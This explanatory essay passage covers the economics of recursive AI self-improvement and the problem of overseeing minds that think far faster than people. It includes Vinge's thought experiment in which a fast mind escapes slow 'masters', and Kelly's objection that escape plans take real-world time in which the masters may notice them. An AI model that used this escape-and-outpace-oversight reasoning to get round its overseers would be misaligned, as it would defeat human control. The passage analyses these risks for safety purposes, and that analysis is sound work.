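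In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) examine this kind of research in today's AI industry. They ask when better AI would keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in staff or computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and calculate that each extra point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for this acceleration to continue.

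Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. The index rose by 16 points between two Claude models, the first released in February 2025, and engineers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, have reported that it makes them four times as productive (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). The researchers think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would put the true gain further below the threshold. But the gain per point also seems to be growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

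They expect bottlenecks here too. AI research needs experiments, which use scarce computing power, as well as data and human judgement. In one of their examples, training a model requires two processes with efficiencies A₁ and A₂, whose computing costs add up. The overall efficiency, A, is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If AI improves only A₂, A can never exceed A₁, just as faster thinking can never finish a task in less time than its unaccelerated steps take. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI also begins to improve A₁.

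Fast progress alone doesn't show that AI research has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model in which research can be rapid without amplifying itself, and in which self-amplification can end as further progress gets harder.

### Overseers with less time to think

A mind no better than ours can still be hard to supervise because of its speed. At k = 1,000, a person checking its reasoning at the pace of ordinary thought would need about half a working year for each clock hour.

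Vinge asks us to imagine being locked in our homes by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. He has little doubt that we would find a way out within some years of our time. Three years for us would be about a minute and a half for the masters. He concludes that confining such a mind is impractical, unlike the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine superhuman devices and safely examine and use their results.

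Kelly's objection to thinkism also applies to escape plans. A prisoner who knows little about the locks can't work out everything by thinking, and each test of a plan takes time in the outside world, where the masters may notice it. This makes Vinge's conclusion less certain, but the objection is weak if the prisoner already has good information or needs only one attempt.

Cunningham and colleagues warn that a sudden rise in AI capabilities would also leave society as a whole less time to put technical and social safeguards in place, and that regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* argues that AI that could take control before anyone reacted would call for a very different approach from AI that developed over decades.

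Overseers of a digital emulation could run it for a few seconds, pause it, and read its work for as long as they liked. But this gives up most of the advantage of speed. Similarly, Vinge thinks that any rules built into a superhuman mind that were strict enough to work would make it less capable than an unrestricted one, and that competition would favour people who left the rules out.
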